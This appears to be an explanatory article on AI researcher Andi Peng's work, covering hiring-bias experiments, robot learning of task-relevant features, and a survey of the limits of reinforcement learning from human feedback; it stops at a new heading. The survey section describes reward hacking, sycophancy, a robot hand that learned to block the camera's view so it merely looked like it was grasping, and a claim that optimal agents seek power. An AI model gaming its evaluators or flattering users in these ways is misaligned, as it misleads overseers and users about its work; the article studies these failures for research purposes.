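# Andi Peng on learning from human feedback and the limits of RLHF

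## Hiring experiments and the basics of learning from human feedback, 2019 to 2022

Andi Peng is an AI researcher who studies how machines can use human judgements to learn what people want. In her first experiments, she studied how people choose between job candidates and how a machine's advice changes their choices. She later worked on robots and language models, and in 2023 she co-authored a survey of the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for shaping how chatbots behave.

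Peng earned degrees in cognitive science and global affairs at Yale, worked as a security engineer at Facebook and spent nine months on federal science policy in Washington. She then joined Microsoft Research's 2018 AI residency, a one-year research post. Six weeks in, she told Microsoft in an interview that both her degrees had the same underlying question: "how do decisions get made in the real world", especially under risk and uncertainty.

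According to the news list on Peng's own site, she began a PhD at MIT under Pulkit Agrawal in September 2020, received a master's degree in February 2023 and passed her qualifying exams that November. She started at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in May 2024. The list ends there, with no entry for a finished doctorate. An undated biography from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes her as leading national security safety evaluations at Anthropic and as a PhD student at MIT, so whether she completed the degree is unconfirmed. eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* lists her among the five founders of humans&. The company was three months old in January 2026, according to *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026). She reportedly left it in July 2026.

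### How a machine learns from human judgements

An AI system chooses each action, such as moving a robot arm or writing the next word of an answer, by following a policy, a rule that is usually a neural network. One way to get a policy is imitation learning, which trains it to copy demonstrations of a task, so nobody has to specify the goal. Imitation learning is vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets in use. For example, a policy trained to copy careful drivers may handle a skid badly because its training included very few examples of how to get out of one.

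The alternative is to write the goal as a reward function, a formula that scores how good a state or behaviour is, and let the system find a high-scoring policy by trial and error. That works for a board game, where the rules define winning, but nobody knows how to write the formula for a helpful answer.

RLHF gets around the problem by learning the formula from people, in three steps. First, people look at pairs of behaviours or answers and pick the better one, which is called a preference comparison. Developers then fit a reward model, a reward function learned from those judgements. Finally, they train the policy to score well on the reward model, which can grade far more attempts than people could read.

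The middle step needs an assumption about how a person's choice relates to the reward. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and only the difference between them affects the probability. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, A has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

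The formula allows for random errors, since a person who slightly prefers A will sometimes pick B. It has no separate term for bias, so if people consistently lean towards one kind of option for reasons unrelated to quality, the fitted reward for that kind of option goes up. Researchers have to measure how large and consistent such leanings are, as Peng's two hiring studies did for gender.

### The 2019 study: changing who is on the list

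Recruiters often see candidates only after software has filtered them. LinkedIn, for instance, adjusts its recruiter search so that each page shows the same proportion of women as the full set of matching profiles. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, tested whether adjusting the mix of men and women on a candidate list also removes gender bias from people's choices.

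More than 4,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each saw eight fictional candidates in one of 14 professions and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers modelled the profiles on real online biographies, kept education and experience similar, and dropped profiles that people in a pilot chose too often or too rarely. They assigned gender at random by changing only the first name and the pronouns. For example, some participants saw an orthopaedic surgeon named Robert, while others saw the same profile with the name Mary. In each profession, 100 people saw a list with two women out of eight, 100 saw four women and 100 saw six.

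If gender plays no part, the number of women among the four picks follows the hypergeometric distribution, as if the four were drawn at random from the eight candidates. On a balanced list, about 51 of 100 people should pick two women, 23 should pick one, 23 should pick three, 1.4 should pick none and 1.4 should pick four. The paper defines bias purely statistically, as a departure from these expected counts measured by a chi-square test, and attaches no view of fairness to it.

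When candidate lists had equal numbers of men and women, ten of the 14 professions showed no significant bias. Women are 3.5% of plumbers but got 50% of the picks, and they are 5.3% of orthopaedic surgeons but got 47%. Peng and colleagues suggest that in some such professions the imbalance may come entirely from a shortage of female candidates. They acknowledge that this shortage also limits the remedy, since there are too few female plumbers for recruiters to balance every list.

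Picks for the other four professions differed from chance even with balanced lists. Women got 60% of the picks for obstetrician-gynaecologists (OBGYNs) and 58% for nannies. For OBGYNs, 16 people out of 100 chose all four women. Participants favoured men slightly for dermatologists (45% women) and urologists (47%). No mix of candidates fully removed the preference for women as OBGYNs and nannies, which came mostly from female participants.

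The urologist result is much weaker than its p-value of 0.005 suggests. Orthopaedic surgeons had the same 47% and counted as unbiased. Nearly all of the chi-square statistic for urologists comes from six people who picked no women, where chance predicts 1.4 such people, and chi-square tests are unreliable when the expected count is that small. The OBGYN and nanny results don't have this problem, because the average number of women chosen was also well outside the range expected by chance.

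Peng and colleagues also report that the bias disappeared when they counted only each person's first choice. They suggest that people focus on competence when picking one candidate and rely on mental shortcuts as the task gets longer. This is plausible for nannies, where the share of women fell from 58% to 53%. For OBGYNs, the preference barely changed, with the share going from 60% to 59%. That result lost significance because one pick per person provides less data than four.

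When the researchers split participants by gender, they found that in some professions men and women had opposite biases, which cancelled out in the totals and made the profession look unbiased. They ran many such subgroup tests, and some of those findings are probably due to chance. Participants' stated reasons also did little to explain their choices. They said openly that a friend would want a female OBGYN, were less willing to say the equivalent about male urologists, and often gave justifications that did not fit the pattern of their picks.

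### The 2022 study: changing who gives the advice

The first study did not use a working AI system to recommend candidates. Peng and her Microsoft colleagues ran a second study in August and September 2019 that did. They published it at the AI conference AAAI as *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), by which time Peng was at MIT. They also gave the task a right answer so that they could measure accuracy as well as bias.

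They collected 397,907 real biographies from the web, masked the names and removed the opening sentence, which states the person's occupation. Participants, again from Mechanical Turk, saw eight biographies and had to find the four people who held a given job. The other four held a similar job. The pairs were attorney and paralegal, surgeon and physician, and professor and teacher. Each group of four had two women and two men. There were 200 lists of eight for each of the six occupations.

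Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from one of three models, and no one could take part in more than one condition. The first model was a bag of words, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, so a person can inspect what drives a prediction. The second was a small neural network, which is harder to interpret. The third made its recommendations by coin flip. The screen looked the same for all three models and showed only the recommendation, without a reason or confidence level. The instructions told participants they could ignore the recommendations.

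Accuracy here is the true positive rate, the share of real job-holders that a person picked. Guessing gives 0.50. The gender gap is that rate for women minus that rate for men, so a positive number favours women. An asterisk marks a gap that differs from zero at p < 0.01.

| Occupation | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with network | Accuracy, with bag of words | Gap, alone | Gap, with network | Gap, with bag of words |
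|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Paralegal | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.09* | 0.03 | 0.15* |
| Physician | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.66 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Surgeon | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.16* |
| Professor | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Teacher | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.10* | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Both trained models made people more accurate in every occupation, and the coin-flip recommendations did not significantly reduce accuracy. But people helped by a trained model were still less accurate than the model alone. The two models scored between 0.78 and 0.89 on their own, so people would have done better to accept every recommendation.

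The two models affected gender bias differently. People working alone favoured women as paralegals and teachers, but neither gap remained significant among people working with the neural network. People working with the bag-of-words model were more accurate than those with the neural network, but also more biased. The paralegal gap widened, and a new gap of 0.16 appeared in favour of men as surgeons, the same size as the model's own.

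Peng and colleagues trace the difference to how readily people followed bad advice. When the bag of words was wrong, people followed its advice 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation. For the neural network, the range was 50% to 66%, about the same as for the coin flips. The researchers suggest that people may trust a bag of words more because it is easier to understand. That is hard to reconcile with the design, in which participants saw eight recommendations with no explanation. Alternatively, the simpler model's mistakes may look more sensible because they depend on words that a human reader would also notice. The researchers found that people working alone agreed with the two models about equally often, but they measured this across all decisions, not separately for the wrong ones.

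The claim that the neural network reduced people's bias also calls for caution. According to the text, the network alone had no significant gender bias, but the paper's table marks significant bias for paralegals, physicians and surgeons. The published tests check whether each gap differs from zero, not whether the gap with the network differs from the gap without it, which is the comparison the claim depends on. Among people who got coin-flip advice, the surgeon gap was a significant 0.13 in favour of men, against 0.06 for people working alone. Coin flips are unrelated to gender, so this difference gives some idea of how much the gaps vary between groups of participants. The bag-of-words result for surgeons is easier to believe, because the model had the same bias and people demonstrably followed its errors.

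The paper's counts contain a smaller inconsistency. It reports 1,600 tasks per condition, but 200 lists for each of six occupations make 1,200, and only 1,200 fits its total of 38,400 judgements.

Peng and colleagues call using opaque models to correct bias a shortcut, and they do not recommend it. They would rather find direct methods, such as making people justify their decisions where there is a risk of bias.

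The participants in both studies were paid online workers in the United States who spent a few minutes on each task, not recruiters with a post to fill. They met no candidates and faced no consequences for a bad choice. Both studies treat gender as binary, and the first asked participants to recommend candidates to a friend, which may differ from what people would choose for themselves. The papers acknowledge most of these limits, and the second warns that its results may not carry over to deployed systems.

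### Human choices as a training signal

Neither paper discusses reward models or draws the connection to RLHF, so the following is an inference from the published numbers.

When the 100 people choosing from a balanced list of OBGYNs picked a woman and left out a man, each such pair can be treated as a preference comparison that the woman won. Their choices yield 1,022 comparisons between a chosen and an unchosen candidate of different genders, and women won 675 of them, or 66%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.67 for being a woman, on profiles that were otherwise the same on average. For plumbers, the same calculation gives 49% and a difference close to zero. Collecting more judgements would make the 0.67 estimate more precise but would not remove the difference.

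Whether it should be removed is a separate question. Many patients want a female gynaecologist, and it might be right for a system built to serve them to learn that preference. An employer who used the same system to screen applicants could be breaking the law. The choices look identical in the data in both cases, so somebody has to decide before fitting the model which leanings are preferences to respect and which are errors to remove.

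Pooling men's and women's feedback is also a problem. If the two groups lean in opposite directions, a single reward function fitted to everyone can come out neutral and match neither group.

The second study is relevant to the practice of giving human judges an AI assistant, which is tempting when the material is hard to judge. Its participants became more accurate with help, but they also repeated some of the assistant's mistakes. A developer who chose the assistant that led to the most accurate labels would have picked the bag-of-words model, which also led to the larger gender gaps for paralegals and surgeons.

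The sizes of these effects are specific to hiring and would not transfer to comparisons of chatbot answers. But using online workers weakens conclusions about learning from human feedback less than conclusions about recruiters, because AI developers also pay online workers to compare answers.

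## Teaching robots which features of a task matter, 2022 to 2024

At MIT, Peng turned to robots that learn from only a few examples. Suppose a person wants a robot to fetch a mug, whatever its colour, and demonstrates the task three times, always with a red mug on the left of the table. The demonstrations fit "fetch the red object" and "fetch whatever is on the left" just as well as "fetch the mug". A policy trained to imitate them may follow any of these rules, and the difference may not show until the mug's colour or position changes.

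More varied demonstrations would show a robot which features matter to someone, but giving them takes time, and almost anything in a kitchen can vary. Between 2022 and 2024, Peng co-wrote a series of papers on less time-consuming ways to find this out. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) argued that a robot should first learn a good representation, meaning the set of features it uses to describe a situation, and only then learn the task.

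### Measuring whether two representations match

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, turned this argument into a mathematical definition. They write φ_H for the person's representation and φ_R for the robot's. Each converts an observation of the scene, o_H or o_R, into a list of numbers. The alignment between the two is

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

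The first term measures how well the robot's features can reproduce the person's, using the best linear map F from one to the other. F can only take weighted sums of the robot's features, because learning a more complicated conversion would require too many labels from the person. The formula squares the errors and adds them up over all scenes s (strictly, over sequences of states). The second term subtracts a penalty λ for every feature the robot uses, which discourages irrelevant ones.

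Suppose there are four scenes, containing a red mug, a blue mug, a red bowl and a blue bowl, and a person whose only feature is whether the object is a mug. A robot with the same feature reproduces it perfectly and scores −λ. A robot that also records whether the object is red makes no errors either, but it loses another λ for the extra feature and scores −2λ. A robot that records only redness does worst when λ is small. Its best weight is 0.5, which leaves a total error of 1.5 and a score of −1.5 − λ.

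Without the blue mug and the red bowl, redness predicts "mug" perfectly, so the wrong feature scores as well as the right one. Having only a few demonstrations creates this problem, which is why the sum has to cover scenes the robot has never seen.

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and compared four kinds of representation.

| Representation | In the mug task | Advantage | Drawback |
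|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Every pixel from the camera | Discards nothing | Needs huge amounts of varied data |
| Feature set | Separate measures, such as object type or distance from a laptop | Easy to read, and needs less data | Someone has to think of every feature |
| Feature embedding | A short list of numbers learned by a neural network | Compact | May miss what the person cares about |
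| Graph | Objects and their relations, such as "mug on table" | Easy to read | Takes a lot of work to build |

They found few studies that had measured alignment. In one, embeddings trained with human input were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In another, feature sets had a third of the error of raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. They conclude that more structure improves alignment but always requires more human effort.

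They also admit that they have no practical way to maximise ψ, because the formula needs the value of φ_H in every scene and nobody can observe φ_H directly. In later papers, Peng looks for ways to get parts of φ_H from a person with little effort, instead of trying to compute ψ.

### Asking the user after a failure

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, start with a robot that worked in the factory and fails in someone's home. Their own example is a glass mug that confuses a robot trained on ceramic and metal ones. With colour instead of material, the method works like this:

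1. The robot tries to fetch the blue mug, and the user reports that it failed.
2. The user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. The system edits the image of the scene by changing, adding or removing objects, and runs the old policy on the edited versions. It looks for the fewest changes that make the policy's actions match the demonstration. Here, turning the mug red is enough.
4. The user sees the failed attempt and the successful one, and says whether the colour should matter.
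5. If it shouldn't, the system copies the demonstration with the mug in every available colour, keeps the actions the same, and trains the policy further on the copies.

The edited scenes are called counterfactuals. They show the user what the policy was sensitive to, which is hard to see from a robot crashing into a coffee table. The user then says whether the policy should be sensitive to that, which can't be learned from its behaviour. A user who wants only the blue mug would answer differently at step 4, and the system would make no copies.

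The researchers tested the method in three simulated settings. In the simplest, a dot moves to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In VIMA, a robot arm moves objects around a table, and the objects can have 29 shapes and 81 colours or textures.

Twenty people each worked through 12 failures. They first named the cause from the failed behaviour alone, then answered again with a counterfactual. Counterfactuals made them significantly more accurate in all three settings (p < 0.001), with the largest gain in VIMA. In an earlier pilot without counterfactuals, none of five people did better than chance in VIMA.

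The size of this benefit is hard to judge. The paper calls the study "between-subject", but it describes everyone answering first without the counterfactual, so some of the gain may come from seeing the question a second time. The counterfactual also nearly reveals the answer, since it shows the same scene with the responsible feature changed. A program supplied the demonstrations behind the counterfactuals, but a real user would have to provide them.

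Participants could usually tell when a feature mattered to a task. When the task depended on the changed feature, as in "go to the blue object", they correctly rejected the change 79% of the time, which shows they were paying attention to the goal. Wrong answers, which made up the other 21%, could train the robot to ignore something the user cares about, and the system would repeat the mistake in every copied demonstration.

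For the retraining test, Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what to vary in the copies: at random, from people's answers without counterfactuals, from their answers with them, and with perfect knowledge. More accurate feedback led to better policies. But they simulated the two human conditions from people's average accuracy. If people were right 70% of the time, for example, the program varied the correct feature 70% of the time and a random one otherwise. Real mistakes are less random, and people may tend to choose the same wrong feature.

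The method also needs a list of features that might change and software that can edit each one in an image. The search tried possibilities one by one, using inside information about the order of the objects. This is manageable on a simulated table, but a real kitchen has far more objects and properties.

### Filtering what the robot sees

Much of what the user has to explain in step 4 is common sense. For example, most people who ask for a mug will accept any colour, and a language model can predict this without the user's input. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use such predictions to build a state abstraction, a simplified description of a scene that keeps only what matters for the task. They call the method language-guided abstraction (LGA).

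LGA first turns the robot's view into a list of objects and their properties. It then gives GPT-4 the instruction and asks, for each object type and each colour, whether the target could be that type or colour. In VIMA, this takes 110 yes-or-no questions per target. For "bring me a mug", the answers should be yes for mugs, no for bowls and yes for all 81 colours. LGA converts the answers into a mask over the image, with ones for the pixels of relevant objects and zeros elsewhere. A red mug and a blue mug of the same shape in the same place produce the same mask, so the policy cannot rely on colour.

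In ordinary imitation learning with instructions, the policy receives the full image s and the instruction ℓ and learns to predict the demonstrated action a. LGA replaces both inputs with the filtered image f(s, ℓ), and training minimises

E ‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖²

The policy never receives the words of the instruction. It can follow a new one, such as "bring me a fruit", after training only on apples and tomatoes, as long as GPT-4 picks out the fruit.

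The researchers trained policies on 10 to 50 demonstrations of 13 tasks in which the simulated arm picked up, rotated or swept objects. At every number of demonstrations, LGA succeeded more often than the imitation baselines, including one that used noise to make the policy more robust and another that received outlines of the objects. It performed about as well as a version in which people chose the relevant features by hand, and 18 participants spent significantly less time on the list of features when GPT-4 had filled it in for them (p < 0.001). LGA also performed better when the researchers changed the colours of the objects or added distractors after training.

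LGA's perception was perfect in these tests because the simulator supplied the outline and name of every object. The language model made some errors. The list that GPT-4 prepared for the user study counts plain yellow and dark green as "multiple colors". The researchers' reference answers also contain errors. Their list of consonants omits the letter T, which GPT-4 correctly included.

On a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the researchers trained one policy to bring fruit and another to throw away a drink, each from a single demonstration. They report that both worked "consistently" with new objects and distractors, but give no success rate. Most failures happened because the vision software found an object but couldn't describe it properly. The robot also planned its whole sequence of actions from the first image, so the test shows little about tasks where things change while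 the robot is acting.

### Preferences that the instruction leaves out

Someone who tells a robot "Bring me the mug" may not mention that they'd rather not have coffee spilled on their laptop. Two extensions of LGA try to infer such preferences from how people behave. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ even though LGA's filter treats the scenes as the same. GPT-4 then suggests preferences that would explain the difference, and the system asks the user if no suggestion stands out. The method had the higher success rate overall in nine simulated scenarios, but the improvement was significant in only four, with five test scenes per policy. Twelve people found it much less effort to state a preference in words than to edit a list of features. A Spot robot that had seen someone avoid a drill also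 avoided a laptop, apparently because the inferred preference was about electronics in general.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, learn a reward function instead of a policy. Their method, ALGAE, assumes that people choose a path with probability proportional to exp(reward), which is the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two paths. ALGAE fits a reward to the demonstrations using the features it has so far, then computes the best path under that reward. If that path passes over the laptop and the demonstrated path doesn't, GPT-4o should identify distance from the laptop as the missing feature and write code to calculate it. ALGAE then refits the reward and repeats the process until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

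In one test, a simulated arm carried a coffee cup. The table gives the scores when the researchers moved the destination after training, from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. "Language model alone" is the better of two versions that proposed features without comparing paths.

| The person wants the cup | ALGAE | Language model alone | Raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
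| Close to the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Away from the person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Rewards learned from the raw state were no better than picking a path at random, which strongly supports choosing features first. ALGAE clearly did better than asking a language model alone for the laptop, but the difference for the table is within the noise of three training runs, and there is none for the person, although the text reports that ALGAE did better on every feature. ALGAE also had help deciding when to stop, because the researchers compared the two paths using the true features, which no real robot would have.

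### Where the approach breaks down

All of these methods need features that someone can name. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that relative position, for instance, is hard to capture in their filter, and that they didn't test it rigorously. They also wrote the instructions themselves, so the wording suited the features better than ordinary users' wording would.

Bobu, who now runs a robotics lab at MIT, has continued this line of work, and one of the lab's studies shows how much the wording matters. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines what a person says with a physical correction, such as a nudge of the steering wheel. A language model estimates which features the person means, how the weights of those features should change, and how certain these estimates are. When the estimates are less certain, the physical correction counts for more.

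With simulated users, words alone worked about as well as words plus physical corrections. With 15 non-experts in a driving simulator, the combination was significantly more accurate than words alone (p = 0.015), and people preferred it. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the system's features. Results from simulated users therefore probably overstate how well language works on its own. The reported reduction in error compared with physical corrections alone also depends on the task. It is over 70% in the abstract, but was 56% for the simulated robot arm.

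A second weakness is that LGA deletes whatever the language model labels irrelevant. If GPT-4 wrongly excludes the mug, more demonstrations cannot restore it. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, also from Bobu's lab, tested a less drastic alternative on a robot handing over a coffee mug. Their system keeps all the inputs. During training, it adds random noise to those the language model labels irrelevant and penalises the reward model if its score changes. The reward model learns to ignore these inputs in most cases, but can still use one if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence that it matters.

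This worked well with imperfect masks, while outright deletion did poorly. The method was up to 15% better than earlier language-based reward learning and needed up to 4.7 times less data. Its rewards also carried over to a real robot arm, though two experts had to provide 1,200 demonstrations. The deletion result comes from reward models with 19 inputs, so it may not fully apply to LGA, which filters images. Peng and colleagues also tried a similar safeguard in LGA by giving the policy the original image alongside the mask, and that version handled changed scenes too.

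Vague instructions remain difficult. Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5 commands such as "stay away" along with a demonstration and the shortest path to compare it with, an approach they take from ALGAE. In tests where only one feature mattered, GPT-5 recovered the intended meaning 76.4% of the time. With the clarified commands, the mask included fewer irrelevant inputs, but the share of relevant inputs it kept fell from 91% to 88%, even though the paper reports that every measure improved.

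Better language models should reduce plain errors, such as counting yellow as several colours, but they can't supply a preference that is peculiar to one person and hasn't been expressed. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot look for such gaps. If someone holds a mug upright in every demonstration but moves it past a laptop at very different distances, the system treats the laptop's importance as uncertain, explains this in words and asks for demonstrations that settle the question. Asking is safer than guessing because the variation could also mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop.

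The tasks in Peng's papers are simple, and choosing the right object or path is most of the problem. A robot that has learned which features matter can still fail at longer household tasks for other reasons, such as dropping an object. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots. On ten tasks that the team reviewed in both 2025 and 2026, the rate of full success rose from 20% to 36%. Falls became rarer, but failures of dexterity, mostly in picking up or placing objects accurately, were about as common as before.

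## The 2023 survey of RLHF's limits and Peng's work on richer feedback

Peng's robots had to learn one person's wishes about a simple task. Developers of language models use RLHF to train chatbots that answer millions of people well on almost any subject, and they learn what "well" means largely from preference comparisons. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) survey the ways this can fail. They ran no experiments of their own but reviewed more than 250 papers, according to a post announcing the survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*.

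Peng is one of the survey's 32 authors. The contribution statement lists Stephen Casper and Xander Davies as the central writers and organisers, Peng among 25 people who helped write and plan the paper, and five others as advisors. It doesn't record who wrote which part, so no claim can be attributed to her alone.

The survey cites four papers Peng co-wrote, including both hiring studies. It uses the hiring studies to support the claim that the make-up of a group of evaluators can cause "implicit biases that models then amplify during training". But neither study trained a model on participants' choices, so they can't show this amplification.

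Casper and colleagues sort 23 problems by the part of RLHF they affect. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF.

| Part of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

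### Problems with the human feedback

People giving feedback can only judge what they see. In one experiment the survey describes, people watched flat images of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. Casper and colleagues call this problem tractable because developers can give people more information.

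People can misjudge a model's output even when they have all the information. In another study, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. The survey classes this problem as fundamental because human ability is limited and the tasks will get harder.

This matters because a reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them. If evaluators can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one, training will favour confidence. Training can also produce sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear. According to the survey, sycophancy also appears in models before RLHF, and in 2023 it was unclear how much RLHF added.

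Comparisons also don't record how strongly someone prefers an option. Suppose an evaluator always rates type A answers 1. The evaluator rates type B answers 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value in the other 60% and rates them 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward about 0.41 higher than B, even though B's average rating is 4.

### Problems with the reward model

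Evaluators often disagree. Three well-known RLHF projects reported agreement of 63% to 77%, either among evaluators or between evaluators and researchers. A standard reward model treats the disagreement as random error. If 60% of people like blunt answers and 40% like gentle ones, the model will score blunt answers higher, and a policy trained to maximise that score will be blunt with everyone.

A reward model can go wrong even when every judgement is correct. Chatbots can fail in the same way as the robot that learned "fetch the red object" instead of "fetch the mug". If the better answers in the training data also tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to score length. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a separate review, likewise concludes that current methods often learn correlations instead of the causes of people's feedback. In *Lessons from aligning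 robots to human preferences*, Anca Dragan, an advisor on the survey of RLHF's limits, attributes similar problems in large language models to misinterpreted feedback and to confounding variables that are easier to learn than the values themselves.

Training the policy then makes such errors worse, because it searches for whatever scores highest. This is reward hacking: getting a high score without achieving the goal behind it. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty. In a common version, training maximises

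E[r̂(x)] − β · KL(π_new ‖ π_base)

Here r̂(x) is the reward model's score for an answer x, and the KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the original model. Without the penalty, language models often learn to write high-scoring nonsense. A large β prevents that but also limits what the model can learn from feedback. The penalty keeps the policy close to answers the reward model can score reasonably well, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

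### Problems with the policy

Even a perfect reward model would leave some problems, such as mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's answers. If one answer scores 1.0 and another 0.9, the highest-scoring policy gives the first every time. That is fine for arithmetic but bad for requests that call for variety, such as inventing characters for a story. Casper and colleagues consider this problem tractable because developers can instead train a policy to match a desired mix of answers.

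Another problem arises when developers train the reward model and policy in turns. Suppose the reward model overrates flattery and underrates frank criticism. The policy will produce more flattery and less criticism, until evaluators see too little criticism to correct its score. New comparisons help only if the policy still produces varied responses.

The survey's most contentious entry is that "optimal RL agents tend to seek power", because power helps with almost any goal. The mathematical results behind this claim apply to optimal agents, and trained chatbots are not optimal. For language models, the survey gives the examples of a hypothetical chatbot that steers users away from difficult topics and of sycophancy. But people reward agreement, which is a simpler explanation for sycophancy.

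### How firm is the line between tractable and fundamental?

An appendix justifies each label, usually in one or two sentences, but some of the reasons don't fit the definitions. Casper and colleagues call a reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases fundamental because nobody can eliminate them, but they call human carelessness tractable while accepting that nobody can eliminate it either. They also label the problem of representing a diverse society with one reward function "fundamental", even though the appendix describes it as a limitation of AI alignment in general "instead of" a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

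They acknowledge that the distinction isn't sharp. It works best for problems caused by the human judge. Better pay and instructions can reduce careless errors but won't enable people to assess work they can't understand. For other problems, "fundamental" often just means that some imperfection will remain, which is true of any learned system and is a poor guide to how much harm the imperfection will do.

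### Other safety measures and disclosure

Casper and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so that one measure can catch what another misses. They say developers should search for inputs that trigger bad behaviour and train against them, have both their own staff and outsiders test for dangerous capabilities, and study how models work internally. They acknowledge that the other layers may fail in the same cases as RLHF, because many of RLHF's problems are common to machine learning.

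The survey also reviews ways to improve RLHF. An AI assistant can help people judge answers, but in three experiments people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Evaluators can also rate particular parts or qualities of an answer, which should give a better reward model but costs more to collect.

The disclosure proposals ask companies to explain, to the public or to auditors:

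- what data they used before RLHF, how they chose and trained evaluators, and how they picked the examples to judge
- what kind of feedback they collected and how they checked its quality
- how they fitted the reward model, including whether they treated disagreement as noise
- how they tested the reward model and the policy
- what audits they carried out, what failures they expect, and how they will monitor the system after release

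The survey suggests telling auditors privately when publication could help someone misuse a model. It leaves open what the law should require. A list like this can't show whether a model is safe, but some items would be very informative. For instance, an outsider who knows that a company treated disagreement as noise can predict that minority preferences will have little influence.

### Asking why one option won

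Peng then worked on one of the problems the survey called "fundamental". Richer feedback takes people more effort, so developers usually settle for comparisons, but a comparison doesn't show why someone preferred one option. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to get some of those reasons with little extra effort from the people giving feedback.

Suppose option A exceeds option B by 1 on feature one and by 2 on feature two, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. A person who cares only about feature one might have weights (2, 0), which make A's reward higher by 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2. A person who cares only about feature two might have weights (0, 1), which also make A's reward higher by 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2. In both cases, the predicted probability that the person will choose A is 0.88. The same is true of any other weights where w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, such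 as (1, 0.5), so repeating the comparison can't show which of these weights the person has.

Asking the person which feature mattered can distinguish weights (2, 0) from weights (0, 1). If the person names feature one, the system infers that feature two was irrelevant. Linguists would call this a pragmatic inference, because it draws on what people imply by leaving something out. The system then swaps the two options' values for feature two and assumes that the person would still choose A. A is now ahead by 1 on feature one and behind by 2 on feature two. Weights (2, 0) still give A a probability of 0.88, but weights (0, 1) give it only 0.12, so they fit the data badly.

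The method also asks directly which option is better on each feature, such as which mushroom has the better colour. Training combines the two kinds of question:

loss = (1 − β) · (error on whole options) + β · (error on single features)

This β is unrelated to the one in the RLHF penalty. The researchers found that a value of 0.5 worked best. Their formal definition of a feature comparison has no "I don't care" answer for irrelevant features, but the pragmatic step makes up for this.

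One explanation can produce many new comparisons, because the system tries every combination of swaps. If only one of six features matters, this gives up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra comparisons. If three matter, it gives at most seven, and if all six matter, it gives none. The method should therefore help most when people care about only a few features.

However, a feature that a person doesn't mention may still matter to them, because people may mention only their main reason. With two features, A still wins after the swap as long as the person named the feature that contributed more. With three, the label can be wrong. If the features contribute 2, 1.5 and 1.5 to A's lead and the person mentions only the first, swapping the values of the other two turns a lead of 5 into a deficit of 1, but the system still records A as the winner. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values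 that appear in the pair, rather than assuming that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant everywhere.

### Mushrooms and flights

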